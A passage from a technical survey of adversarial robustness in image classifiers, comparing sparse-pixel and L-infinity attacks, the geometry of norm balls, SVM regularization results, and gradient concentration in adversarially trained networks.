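The same approach also works on larger images. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, sAT keeps 61.2% accuracy under sAA with 200 changed pixels, compared with 0.0% for a standard network. It is also slightly more accurate on unmodified images, at 86.2% against 83.0%, so sparse training does not always reduce that accuracy.

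### How robust are they really?

Stronger attacks have already lowered the CIFAR-10 figures. Under GRS at 20 pixels, sAT and sTRADES kept 34.8% and 58.0% accuracy. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that GRS and sAA combined reduce these figures to 31.9% and 56.3%. Accuracy varies far more between individual attacks on these two networks than on others, which is a reason to treat even the combined figures with caution.

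Zhong and Liu's patch attacks imply that the true figures are lower still. These attacks place all the changed pixels in small square patches. Two patches of 3 × 3 pixels cover at most 18 pixels, so an attacker who can change any 20 pixels could make the same changes. The patches left the sTRADES network with 46.7% accuracy, about ten points below the combined figure from the stronger scattered attacks. The comparison assumes that both tests used the same sTRADES network, which seems likely because its clean accuracy is 89.8% in both.

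The discrepancy is much larger on ImageNet-100. sAT kept 61.2% accuracy when sAA could choose any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% against two 10 × 10 patches, which cover at most 200 pixels. sAA was free to choose the same pixels as the patches, so it must have missed many successful perturbations. It probably missed them because there are far more ways to choose 200 separate pixels than to place two patches, which makes the search harder.

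sTRADES is still much more robust to sparse attacks on CIFAR-10 than any L-infinity-trained network. On ImageNet-100 the case for sAT is now weak, because most of its apparent advantage disappears under patch attacks.

The patch results also show that protection against one kind of sparse attack only partly carries over to another. A network trained on 3 × 3 patches kept 72.3% accuracy, while sTRADES kept 46.7%. Two such patches fall well within sTRADES's 120-pixel training budget, but a 20-step attack over scattered pixels probably rarely finds them.

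Neither Zhong and Liu's main evaluation nor the one in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes an L-infinity attack on sAT or sTRADES, so how well these networks resist small dense changes remains an open question. Tramèr and Boneh's L1-trained network may resist them because its training changes were spread over hundreds of coordinates. If so, we would expect sAT and sTRADES to be less resistant, because their training images contain large changes at a limited number of pixels. Running AutoAttack on both networks at 4/255 and 8/255 would test this.

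### Why one-step sparse training fails

Sparse training takes a lot of compute because each update uses 20 attack steps. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried using only one step on CIFAR-10 in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. Robust accuracy under sAA at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

The collapse of sAT is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. This also happens in one-step L-infinity training, usually because the attack's perturbations are the wrong size. To test whether size also caused the collapse of sAT, Zhong and colleagues scaled down the one-step perturbations.

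The network trained with a 20-pixel budget classified 77.5% of clean images correctly. With the training perturbations added at a fifth of their full size, accuracy fell to 69.1%, but at full size it rose to 90.4%, higher than on clean images. Since the smaller perturbations lowered accuracy by only about eight points from the clean level, while sAA reduced it to zero, the size of the changes cannot be the main problem. The one-step attack was perturbing the wrong pixels, and sAA's successful perturbations were in largely different places.

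Letting the training attack change more pixels makes it more likely to include useful ones, but with 120 pixels and one step, robust accuracy stayed at 0.0% and clean accuracy fell to 32.5%.

Zhong and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to a rough loss, meaning that a tiny change in the network's weights can greatly change the direction in which training should move them. Under smoothness assumptions about the network, they derive this bound for two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

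$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\epsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_\epsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4L_\theta$$

The left side is the difference between the two gradients of the worst-case loss. On the right, δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations for the two settings of the weights, and the constants limit how fast the network's outputs and their gradients can change. The first term vanishes as the weights get closer together, but the second may not, because a slight change in the weights can make an entirely different set of pixels the worst one to perturb. Two perturbations of 120 pixels each can be up to 27 apart in the L2 norm, compared with up to 3.5 for two L-infinity perturbations with a budget of 8/255.

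A large upper bound allows the loss to be rough but does not prove that it is. Zhong and colleagues found more convincing evidence when they estimated how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. The curvature was stronger in sparse training than in L1, L2 or L-infinity training, even when the sparse attack could change only one pixel, and it increased with the pixel budget.

### How much does smoothing the loss recover?

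Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. They use soft labels, which spread some probability over several classes instead of assigning it all to the correct one. They also mix the loss on clean images with the loss on perturbed ones, so that sudden changes in the worst perturbation have less influence. TRADES already does both, and self-adaptive training adds further soft labels by averaging the network's earlier predictions. All the results below use one attack step per update.

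| One-step training method | Robust accuracy under sAA at 20 pixels (%) |
|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0 |
| sAT with clean loss mixed in | 2.6 |
| sAT with self-adaptive training | 29.3 |
| sTRADES | 31.0 |
| sTRADES with self-adaptive training | 61.4 |
| sTRADES with self-adaptive training and random noise | 63.0 |

Most of the recovery comes from soft labels. Self-adaptive training, which uses them, adds about 30 points to both sAT and sTRADES, while mixing in the clean loss barely helps on its own. Random noise in the training images adds another 1.6 points.

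The best one-step method reaches 63.0% robust accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the best 20-step method with the same additions. It trains in 50 minutes on a single GPU instead of almost five and a half hours. It is slightly more robust than the original 20-step sTRADES, but its clean accuracy is 82.5% rather than 89.8%, so part of the gain in robustness comes with lower accuracy on unmodified images. The 63.0% is also an upper bound from sAA, which missed many successful perturbations on the earlier sparse-trained networks, and patch attacks might lower it considerably.

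## What do the shapes of the L0, L1 and L-infinity balls explain?

Neither the set of small dense changes nor the set of sparse changes contains the other, so training on one does not automatically cover the other. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of coordinates with a threshold, the shapes of these sets also determine how far each image is from being misclassified under each norm and which weights each kind of training favours.

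### A cube, a diamond and a bundle of slices

The ball of a norm is the set of all changes whose size in that norm is at most the budget. The name comes from the L2 norm, whose ball is round. In two dimensions, the L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the L1 ball is a square rotated 45 degrees. In three dimensions, the L-infinity ball is a cube and the L1 ball is an octahedron.

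In d dimensions, the L-infinity ball is a cube with 2^d corners, and at every corner all d coordinates have changed by the full budget. The L1 ball has only 2d corners, each on an axis, where one coordinate has changed by the full budget and the others have not changed.

A linear function over the L-infinity ball (a cube) or the L1 ball always reaches its maximum at a corner. Every coordinate changes at a corner of the cube, but only one changes at a corner of the L1 ball, so the best attack on a linear classifier is dense in the cube and sparse in the L1 ball. Gradient attacks on neural networks take steps that follow the same pattern. Tramèr and Boneh add that the steepest L2 step changes each coordinate in proportion to its gradient.

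The balls of norms between L1 and L2 bulge outwards between the axes. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked several convolutional networks and transformers using $\ell_p$ norms with p from 1 to 2. The best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations came at p between 1.3 and 1.5, which suggests that perturbations become gradually less sparse as the ball gets rounder.

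The L0 set, by contrast, consists of three line segments that cross at the original image when there are three coordinates and only one may change. If two may change, it consists of three rectangles. In a CIFAR-10 image, each choice of 20 pixels gives a 60-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space, and there are about 5.5 × 10^41 such choices.

The L0 count doesn't limit how far a slice extends, so only the pixel range bounds it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a coordinate with the value 0.3 can fall by 0.3 or rise by 0.7. The shape of the set therefore depends on the image, and an attacker can change a mid-grey pixel by at most 0.5, half the maximum change for a black or white one.

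The L1 ball is the usual convex substitute for these slices. If each coordinate can move by up to 1 in either direction, the smallest convex set that contains every change to at most k coordinates is the part of the L1 ball of radius k in which no coordinate moves by more than 1. This set also contains changes that spread a total of k thinly over the whole image, so an L1 limit does not guarantee a sparse perturbation.

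### How large are the usual budgets on CIFAR-10?

A dense perturbation that changes all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L1 norm of 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4 and an L2 norm of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. Changing 20 pixels freely affects up to 60 coordinates by up to 1 each, so the L1 norm is at most 60 and the L2 norm is at most √60 ≈ 7.75.

| Perturbation | Pixels changed | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
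|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate by 8/255 | 1,024 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| 20 pixels, each coordinate by 1 | 20 | 60 | 7.75 | 1 |
| 20 pixels, each coordinate by 8/255 | 20 | 1.9 | 0.24 | 0.031 |

Of the two full perturbations, the dense one is larger in L1 and the sparse one is larger in L2, so we can't tell from their sizes alone which attack is stronger.

The two threat models overlap very little. In the last row of the table, each coordinate moves only about a thirtieth as far as the sparse budget alone would allow. Outside this overlap, robustness to one threat model does not guarantee robustness to the other.

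The same is true of the L1 and L-infinity balls at the budgets that researchers normally use. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, give the condition for neither ball to contain the other:

$$\epsilon_\infty < \epsilon_1 < d\,\epsilon_\infty$$

On CIFAR-10, neither the L-infinity ball with a budget of 8/255 nor the L1 ball contains the other when the L1 budget is between 0.031 and 96.4. The L1 budget of 12 in Zhong and Liu's comparison is well inside this range.

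Croce and Hein tested whether the L1 and L-infinity balls share most of the perturbations that fool a classifier, which they could do even though neither ball contains the other. They used normally trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. None of the adversarial examples from their L1 attack lay in the L-infinity ball, and none from their L-infinity attack lay in the L1 ball. The budgets were small (2 for L1 and 2/255 for L-infinity on CIFAR-10), but the result is consistent with L1 attacks moving toward the axes and L-infinity attacks moving toward the corners of the cube.

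A classifier that resisted every change in a large enough L1 or L2 ball would resist both dense and sparse attacks. To contain every dense change of up to 8/255 and every change to 20 pixels, an L1 ball would need a radius of 96.4. That is eight times the L1 budget of 12, and enough to turn 32 black pixels white. An L2 ball would need a radius of 7.75, more than 15 times the usual 0.5.

### How far is an image from a linear boundary?

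Take a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, which computes w·x + b from the image x and returns the sign of the result. Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For an image with the correct label y, the margin is

$$m = y\,(w\cdot x + b)$$

The classifier is right when the margin m is positive. Adding a change δ to the image changes the margin to m + y w·δ, so the attacker reaches the boundary when y w·δ = −m.

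Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can achieve:

$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

There is always a change that reaches this limit, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary has size

$$\text{distance}_p = \frac{m}{\|w\|_q}$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. For L-infinity attacks it is the L1 norm of the weights, because the attacker changes every coordinate a little and every weight contributes. For L1 attacks it is the L-infinity norm, the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does the most damage by putting the whole perturbation on that weight's coordinate. The L2 norm is its own dual. With more than two classes, the same formula applies to each wrong class, using the difference between its weights and those of the correct class, and the smallest result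 is the distance.

Dense attacks are so effective on images because their damage depends on all the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the damage from an L-infinity attack grows with the number of coordinates, while the size of the attack stays the same. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images, and 99% after they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction.

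L0 has no dual norm, but we can find the fewest changes for a linear classifier directly:

1. For each coordinate, find how far it can move in the harmful direction before it reaches the edge of the pixel range.
2. Multiply this distance by the absolute value of the weight, which gives the largest possible contribution of that coordinate.
3. For pixel L0, add up the contributions of the three colour channels of each pixel.
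4. Add the contributions in order, from the largest down, until the total reaches the margin.

The number of terms in the sum is the minimum number of coordinates or pixels the attacker must change. This minimum is easy to find only because each coordinate contributes independently to a linear classifier's output. In a deep network, changing one pixel can alter the effect of changing another.

Suppose an image's L-infinity distance from the decision boundary of a linear CIFAR-10 classifier is 8/255, and every coordinate can move by 1 in the harmful direction. The classifier's margin on that image is then 3.1% of the sum of its absolute weights. If a single pixel accounts for at least 3.1% of that sum, changing that pixel is enough. If the weight is spread evenly across pixels, the attacker must change 33. The same L-infinity distance is therefore compatible with a sparse attack needing anywhere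 from 1 to 33 pixels.

To survive a 20-pixel attack, a linear classifier must place less than 3.1% of its total weight on its 20 heaviest pixels. A perfectly even spread would place 2.0% there, so there is little room for some pixels to matter more than others. If the coordinates could move by only 0.5, the limit would double to 6.3%, which is still strict. The geometry allows a linear classifier to withstand both budgets, but only with weights far more even than one would expect for photographs.

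### Two classifiers with the same margin

In the next example, both classifiers have a margin of 1, and each coordinate can move by 1. The first classifier has a hundred weights of 0.1, the second has four weights of 0.5, and all their other weights are zero.

| | A hundred weights of 0.1 | Four weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the weights | 10 | 2 |
| Largest weight | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity distance | 0.1 | 0.5 |
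| L1 distance | 10 | 2 |
| L2 distance | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinates needed to reach the boundary | 10 | 2 |

The classifier with four large weights withstands dense changes five times as large as the classifier with many small weights does, but an attacker can defeat it by changing two coordinates rather than ten. The two would score the same on an L2 robustness test.

This is an instance of a general limit. The squared L2 norm of any set of weights is at most the L1 norm times the largest weight, and inserting this into the distance formula gives

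$$\text{distance}_\infty \times \text{distance}_1 \le (\text{distance}_2)^2$$

Both classifiers in the example are exactly at the limit, since 0.1 × 10 and 0.5 × 2 are both 1. A linear classifier at this limit can become more robust in one norm only if it becomes less robust in the other or its L2 distance grows.

### Which weights does each kind of training favour?

Adversarial training for a linear classifier does not need PGD, because the worst perturbation is known exactly. An L-infinity attacker with budget ε lowers the margin by ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to write the training loss for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, in closed form. In the present notation it is

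$$\log\left(1+e^{-(m-\epsilon\|w\|_1)}\right)$$

This is the ordinary loss with a smaller margin. Each unit of weight on coordinate i now reduces the margin by ε, whatever the coordinate contributes. If the coordinate contributes less than ε per unit of weight on average, using it lowers the average worst-case margin, so training tends to reduce its weight towards zero. Coordinates that contribute more than ε can keep large weights. L-infinity training therefore favours a few strong coordinates over many weak ones.

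Against an L1 attacker, the worst-case margin is instead

$$m-\epsilon\,\max_i|w_i|$$

The penalty now depends only on the largest weight. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking that weight and make up for the lost margin by raising smaller ones, which doesn't increase the penalty until one of them becomes the largest. This pushes the weights towards equal size.

An L-infinity budget of 0.2 lowers the margin of the classifier above with a hundred small weights from 1 to −1, but lowers the margin of the one with four large weights only from 1 to 0.6. An L1 budget of 4 lowers the first margin to 0.6 and the second to −1. If the data allowed both solutions, L-infinity training would produce the classifier with four large weights, which an attacker can defeat by changing two coordinates.

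The data may not allow both sets of weights. Four weights of 0.5 produce a margin of 1 only if their coordinates contain a signal about the label that averages 0.5 each, while a hundred weights of 0.1 need a signal of only 0.1 from each coordinate. If no coordinate is informative enough, L-infinity training can't concentrate the weights so heavily without losing accuracy. A single pixel usually carries little information about what a photograph shows, so the effect should be weaker for photographs than for data with a few decisive features.

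Under the linear account, L-infinity training can also make sparse attacks harder, because real training can change the margin and the L2 distance, which the example holds fixed. Suppose a standard classifier had the same hundred weights of 0.1 but a margin of only 0.1. Changing one coordinate would defeat it, so switching to the four large weights and a margin of 1 would improve its robustness to both attacks. The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern, since L-infinity training raised the number of pixels an attacker needs to change but left the networks far weaker against sparse attacks than sparse training did. Testing whether deep networks concentrate their weight in this way requires experiments on the networks themselves.

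### Robust training as a penalty on the weights

Penalties on a classifier's weights were common long before adversarial training. Regularization means adding a penalty such as the L1 norm of the weights to the training loss, usually to keep the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that for the support vector machine, an important kind of linear classifier, adding such a penalty is equivalent to training against an attacker.

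A support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, which is zero for a margin of at least 1 and grows in a straight line as the margin falls below 1. In Xu and colleagues' setting, the attacker has one total budget c to divide among all the training examples. Their result, for an attacker limited by the norm p and the dual norm q, is

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_p\le c}\;\sum_i \text{hinge}(x_i-\delta_i) \;=\; c\,\|w\|_q+\sum_i \text{hinge}(x_i)$$

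The theorem holds because each unit of change can increase the loss on an example by at most the dual norm of the weights, so the whole budget can add no more than c times that norm. The attacker can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong. The hinge loss on that example is already above zero, so all of the change can go toward increasing it. The theorem assumes that no linear classifier can label all the training data correctly, because otherwise some choices of weights would have no such example.

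This attacker has one budget shared across all images, whereas the attacker in ordinary adversarial training may change every image by up to ε. With separate budgets, an image with a large margin adds little or nothing to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed the same effect in logistic regression, where the penalty is inside the loss and shrinks as the classifier becomes confident. An ordinary L1 penalty does not shrink this way because it is added outside the loss.

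L-infinity training and an L1 penalty on the weights push a linear classifier in the same direction, but their effects can differ greatly in practice, so they are not interchangeable, especially in a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks successfully on MNIST against perturbations of 0.25. When they instead put an L1 penalty on the first layer's weights, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and the network stayed above 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let the network train but gave no benefit.

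### Testing the idea on spam and malware

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, turned Xu and colleagues' theorem into a practical rule. A defender who expects sparse attacks should penalise the largest weight, and one who expects L-infinity attacks should penalise the L1 norm. To describe how evenly a classifier spreads its weights, they defined

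$$E=\frac{\|w\|_1}{d\,\|w\|_\infty}$$

This measure is 1 when all the weights are equally large and 1/d when only one is nonzero. With 100 coordinates, the hundred weights of 0.1 would score 1 and the four weights of 0.5 would score 0.04.

Demontis and colleagues compared SVMs with five penalties. Three used the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of the weights, the elastic net combined L1 with L2, and a new penalty they called octagonal combined L1 with L-infinity. The attacker knew the classifier completely. For each test, they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, used half for training and half for testing, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

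For spam, each of 200 features recorded whether a particular word appeared in an email, and the attacker could add or remove words. Each change has size 1, so an attack's L0 and L1 norms are equal, which makes this a direct test of sparse attacks. For malicious PDF files, 114 features counted keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file.

The SVM with the L-infinity penalty was the most secure on both tasks. All the classifiers lost accuracy as the attacker changed more features, but this SVM's accuracy fell most slowly, as the theory predicts. The octagonal SVM was reasonably secure while setting many more weights to zero, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

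Evenness did not perfectly predict security. On the PDF data, the octagonal SVM had less even weights than the standard L2 SVM but was harder to attack. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the rule that attackers cannot remove keywords, which the evenness measure ignores. The same problem arises with images. A white pixel cannot get any brighter, so a large weight on it is harmless if the attacker would need to brighten it.

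The evidence is much weaker for the other half of the rule, that an L1 penalty gives the best protection against L-infinity attacks. This half is the most relevant to L-infinity training. Demontis and colleagues also attacked a handwritten nine to make the classifier label it an eight, once with an L1 budget equivalent to turning about eight pixels from black to white, and once with an L2 budget. The L-infinity and octagonal SVMs did better against the sparse L1 attack, and the L2 and elastic-net SVMs did better against the dense L2 attack. This was a demonstration on a single image, and the experiments never tested whether an L1 penalty protects best against L-infinity attacks.

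### What follows from robustness to both balls?

A linear classifier that resists all changes within both an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball around an image also resists many changes that lie in neither. Croce and Hein's argument starts from the classifier's flat boundary, which divides the space of images into two halves. If both balls lie on the correct side, then so does every point on a straight line segment between them. The classifier therefore correctly labels the whole convex hull of the two balls, which is the smallest convex set that contains both.

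The convex hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls is much larger than the balls themselves. With an L1 budget of 12 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the hull includes a perturbation that moves every coordinate by 4/255 and then moves 12 of them by a further 0.5. The largest single change is about 0.52 and the total is about 54, so this perturbation far exceeds both budgets. But it is halfway between a full dense perturbation and a full L1 one, so any linear classifier that resists both balls also resists it.

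Croce and Hein calculated how large an L2 ball fits inside the hull. Its radius is

$$r_2=\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}}$$

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. When this ratio is a whole number, α is zero and the formula reduces to √(ε₁ε∞). The limit on the product of the distances gives the same value, since it requires the L2 distance to be at least the square root of the L1 distance times the L-infinity distance.

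For a CIFAR-10 classifier with an L1 budget of 2 and an L-infinity budget of 2/255, the ratio of the budgets is exactly 255 and the guaranteed L2 radius is √(2 × 2/255) ≈ 0.125. Without assuming linearity, we know only that the classifier is correct inside the two balls. Croce and Hein's formula for the largest L2 ball inside their union then gives a radius of 0.037, less than a third as large. This radius also shrinks as the number of coordinates grows, while the radius for the hull stays the same.

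| L1 budget | L-infinity budget | L2 radius from the union | L2 radius from the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/255 | 0.037 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 8/255 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

With the larger budgets in the second row, the guarantee reaches the usual L2 budget of 0.5 only if the classifier is linear. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) makes this comparison and uses it to justify training only against L1 and L-infinity attacks, in the hope that robustness to L2 will follow.

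Many deep networks are only piecewise linear. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, divides the space of images into regions and is linear within each. The hull argument applies as long as the relevant balls fit inside one region. Croce and Hein therefore designed a training penalty that pushes both the region borders and the decision boundaries away from each training image, in L1 and L-infinity distance.

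On CIFAR-10, this produced a network with proven robustness to L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks on 35.4% of 1,000 test images, with respective budgets of 2, 0.1 and 2/255. Networks from the other training methods compared had proven robustness on at most 2% of the images. The gain came with a clean accuracy of only 53%, and the budgets are far below the usual ones.

None of this protects against a 20-pixel attack. Turning one colour pixel from black to white changes the image by 3 in the L1 norm, which already exceeds a budget of 2. A budget of 12 covers four such pixels, but that change lies within the L1 ball, so guaranteeing robustness to it doesn't require the convex hull. Turning five pixels from black to white falls outside both hulls.

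### Can an attacker gain by mixing the two attacks?

The convex hull also applies to attacks that combine dense and sparse perturbations. For example, an attacker could use 60% of the L-infinity budget and 40% of the L1 budget on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh call this an affine attack, and they state in Claim 3 that, against a linear classifier, it is no stronger than choosing the better of the two separate attacks for each image.

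The proof takes one line. If r is a perturbation from one ball, s is a perturbation from the other, and β is the share of the budget that goes to r, then

$$w\cdot(\beta r+(1-\beta)s)=\beta\,(w\cdot r)+(1-\beta)\,(w\cdot s)$$

The effect of the mixture is a weighted average of the two separate effects, so it can't exceed the larger one. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the two balls, which means Claim 3 and Croce and Hein's argument rely on the same fact.

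The octagonal penalty, a weighted sum of the L1 norm and the largest weight, equals the damage that a mixed attacker with a fixed split can do to a linear classifier. Demontis and colleagues introduced it to balance security against sparse weights, but training with it can also be read as training against a mixture of dense and sparse attacks.

The claim can fail for non-linear classifiers, as an example by Tramèr and Boneh shows. One coordinate nearly always equals the label, +1 or −1, while at least 200 others each carry a weak, noisy signal. Their classifier combines the sign of the strong coordinate with the sum of the weak signals. Because it uses only the sign of the strong coordinate, even a very large change there can do only limited damage. It misclassifies at most 35% of inputs when the attacker must choose between a dense and an L1 perturbation.

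A mixed attacker does much better. It can cancel the average signal in all the weak coordinates with two thirds of the L-infinity budget and set the strong coordinate to zero with a third of the L1 budget. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than chance.

Tramèr and Boneh found a smaller effect in a real network. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against whichever of the L1 and L-infinity attacks was stronger on each image. Its accuracy was 61.1% when the attacker had to choose one of the two attacks and 58.0% when the attacker could mix them. They consider this consistent with the network being nearly linear close to the data. But at least 3.1% of all the images survived both separate attacks and not the mixed one, so either the network is not quite linear within the two balls or the separate attacks missed some adversarial examples.

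## Do deep networks trained this way come to depend on few pixels?

L-infinity training concentrates the input gradients of deep networks on fewer pixels, as the linear account predicts. The effect is much weaker than in the example with four large weights, and no experiment has yet shown that this concentration is why attacks on a few pixels succeed.

Close to a given image, a deep network's gradient plays the same role as a linear classifier's weights. For each coordinate, it gives the rate at which the network's score for a class changes as that coordinate changes. Unlike the weights, the gradient differs from image to image, so researchers compute it for many test images and average the results.

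### How to measure concentration

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, looked at attributions, which divide a network's output among the input coordinates. Their main method was Integrated Gradients. It compares the image x with a baseline image u and gives coordinate i the attribution

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-u_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(u+t(x-u)\big)\,dt$$

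where F is the network's output and ∂ᵢF is its gradient for coordinate i. The integral averages this gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image. Multiplying by the difference between the two images then gives the coordinate's contribution to the output.

To measure how concentrated the attributions are, they used the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Duhme and colleagues give the formula for N absolute values sorted from the smallest, c₁, to the largest:

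$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_k}{\|c\|_1}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}$$

The index is 0 when all the values are equal. If m of the N coordinates share the total equally and the rest are 0, it is 1 − m/N. With 100 coordinates, the index is therefore 0 if every weight is 0.1, and 0.96 if four weights are 0.5 and the rest are 0.

### What L-infinity training changed

Chalasani and colleagues compared standard networks with L-infinity-trained ones and with networks trained normally but with an L1 penalty on the weights. The table shows the increase in the average Gini index over the standard network and the loss of accuracy on clean images.

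| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Gini increase, L-infinity training | Accuracy lost (%) | Gini increase, L1 penalty | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |

The CIFAR-10 budget is almost certainly 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, an eighth of the usual budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image, and a network could not keep its accuracy. If all contributing coordinates counted equally, an increase of 0.081 would correspond to about 250 of the 3,072 coordinates no longer contributing. A second attribution method, DeepSHAP, gave similar increases on the other two datasets.

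The L1 penalty raised the index much less than L-infinity training did in these deep networks, although it nearly matched L-infinity training in logistic regression. On a spam dataset, for example, the L1 penalty raised the index by 0.15 and L-infinity training raised it by 0.17. Chalasani and colleagues concluded that sparse attributions in deep networks do not necessarily come from sparse weights. Their theorem that L-infinity training shrinks the weights of weak features covers only single-layer networks.

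In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) repeated the comparison with both Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient. They averaged the Gini index over 1,000 test images that every network classified correctly. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Plain gradient, standard | Plain gradient, L-infinity | Integrated Gradients, standard | Integrated Gradients, L-infinity |
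|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| ImageNette | 1/255 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The plain gradient is a better guide to sparse attacks than Integrated Gradients. Bhusal and colleagues used a baseline of zeros for the latter, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if an attacker could change the network's output a lot by turning it white.

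On CIFAR-10, the increase from 0.49 to 0.68 is what we would see if a gradient spread equally over 51% of the entries became spread equally over 32%. This is a clear change, but 32% of the image is far more than the 2% that a 20-pixel attack alters. The training budget of 0.1 was also about three times the usual one, so ordinary L-infinity training may change the gradient less.

The ImageNette result is weak evidence in either direction. The budget was a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, and training seems to have gone badly, since clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% and robust accuracy reached only 12.2%.

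A single Gini value also doesn't determine how much of the total the most important pixels hold. In a map with an index of 0.68, the top 2% of entries could hold anywhere from about 6% to 70% of the total. To predict what a 20-pixel attack can do, we would need the share held by the top 20 pixels, which neither paper includes in its main results.

The index also depends on the resolution of the map. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) computed it for attribution maps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Making the maps coarser changed the index more for adversarially robust versions of CLIP than for the original. Concentration in single pixels may therefore differ from concentration in patches.

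### Smaller gradients as well as sparser ones

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, measured the gradient's size as well as its shape. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several L-infinity budgets, using five random seeds for each, and also examined Salman's ResNet-50s for ImageNet. On both datasets, L-infinity training reduced the gradient's average L1 norm and increased the share of its entries below a fixed threshold.

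The second result would be hard to interpret alone, because shrinking every entry by the same factor also pushes more of them below the threshold. Lunk and colleagues therefore also computed the Hoyer sparsity,

$$H=\frac{\sqrt{N}-\|c\|_1/\|c\|_2}{\sqrt{N}-1}$$

which stays the same when every entry shrinks by the same factor. It is 0 when all the entries are equally large and 1 when only one is nonzero. This measure also increased with the L-infinity training budget, so the gradients really did become more concentrated.

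Neither training against L2 attacks nor weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, increased the Hoyer sparsity. This is good evidence for the linear account, because the damage from an L2 attack depends on the L2 norm of the gradient, and reducing that norm does not favour a few large entries the way reducing the L1 norm does.

The reduction in the gradient's size counteracts the effect of its concentration on sparse attacks. Suppose the gradient of a standard network has an L1 norm of 100, and the 20 most important pixels account for 5% of that norm. If the network were linear, changing those pixels by the full range would move its score by at most 5. If L-infinity training doubles their share to 10% but cuts the norm to 20, the same change moves the score by at most 2. If both networks have the same margin, the second is harder to fool with 20 pixels, even though its gradient is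 more concentrated.

This may be why L-infinity-trained networks on CIFAR-10 can have sparser gradients than standard networks, even though an attacker must change three to four times as many pixels to fool them. Gradient concentration alone cannot explain why networks fail under sparse attacks, since standard networks have the least concentrated gradients but fail with the fewest pixels changed.

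Lower concentration could help explain why L2-trained networks withstand 10-pixel attacks better than L-infinity-trained ones. But Sehwag's L2-trained and L-infinity-trained networks were almost equally vulnerable to 20-pixel attacks, so a network can fail against those attacks without the extra concentration that L-infinity training produces.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues also extended the linear argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They considered what happens as the amount of data and the number of units grow while the attack budget and the weight decay shrink to zero at matched rates. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss on the data distribution, training then selects one that minimises

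$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

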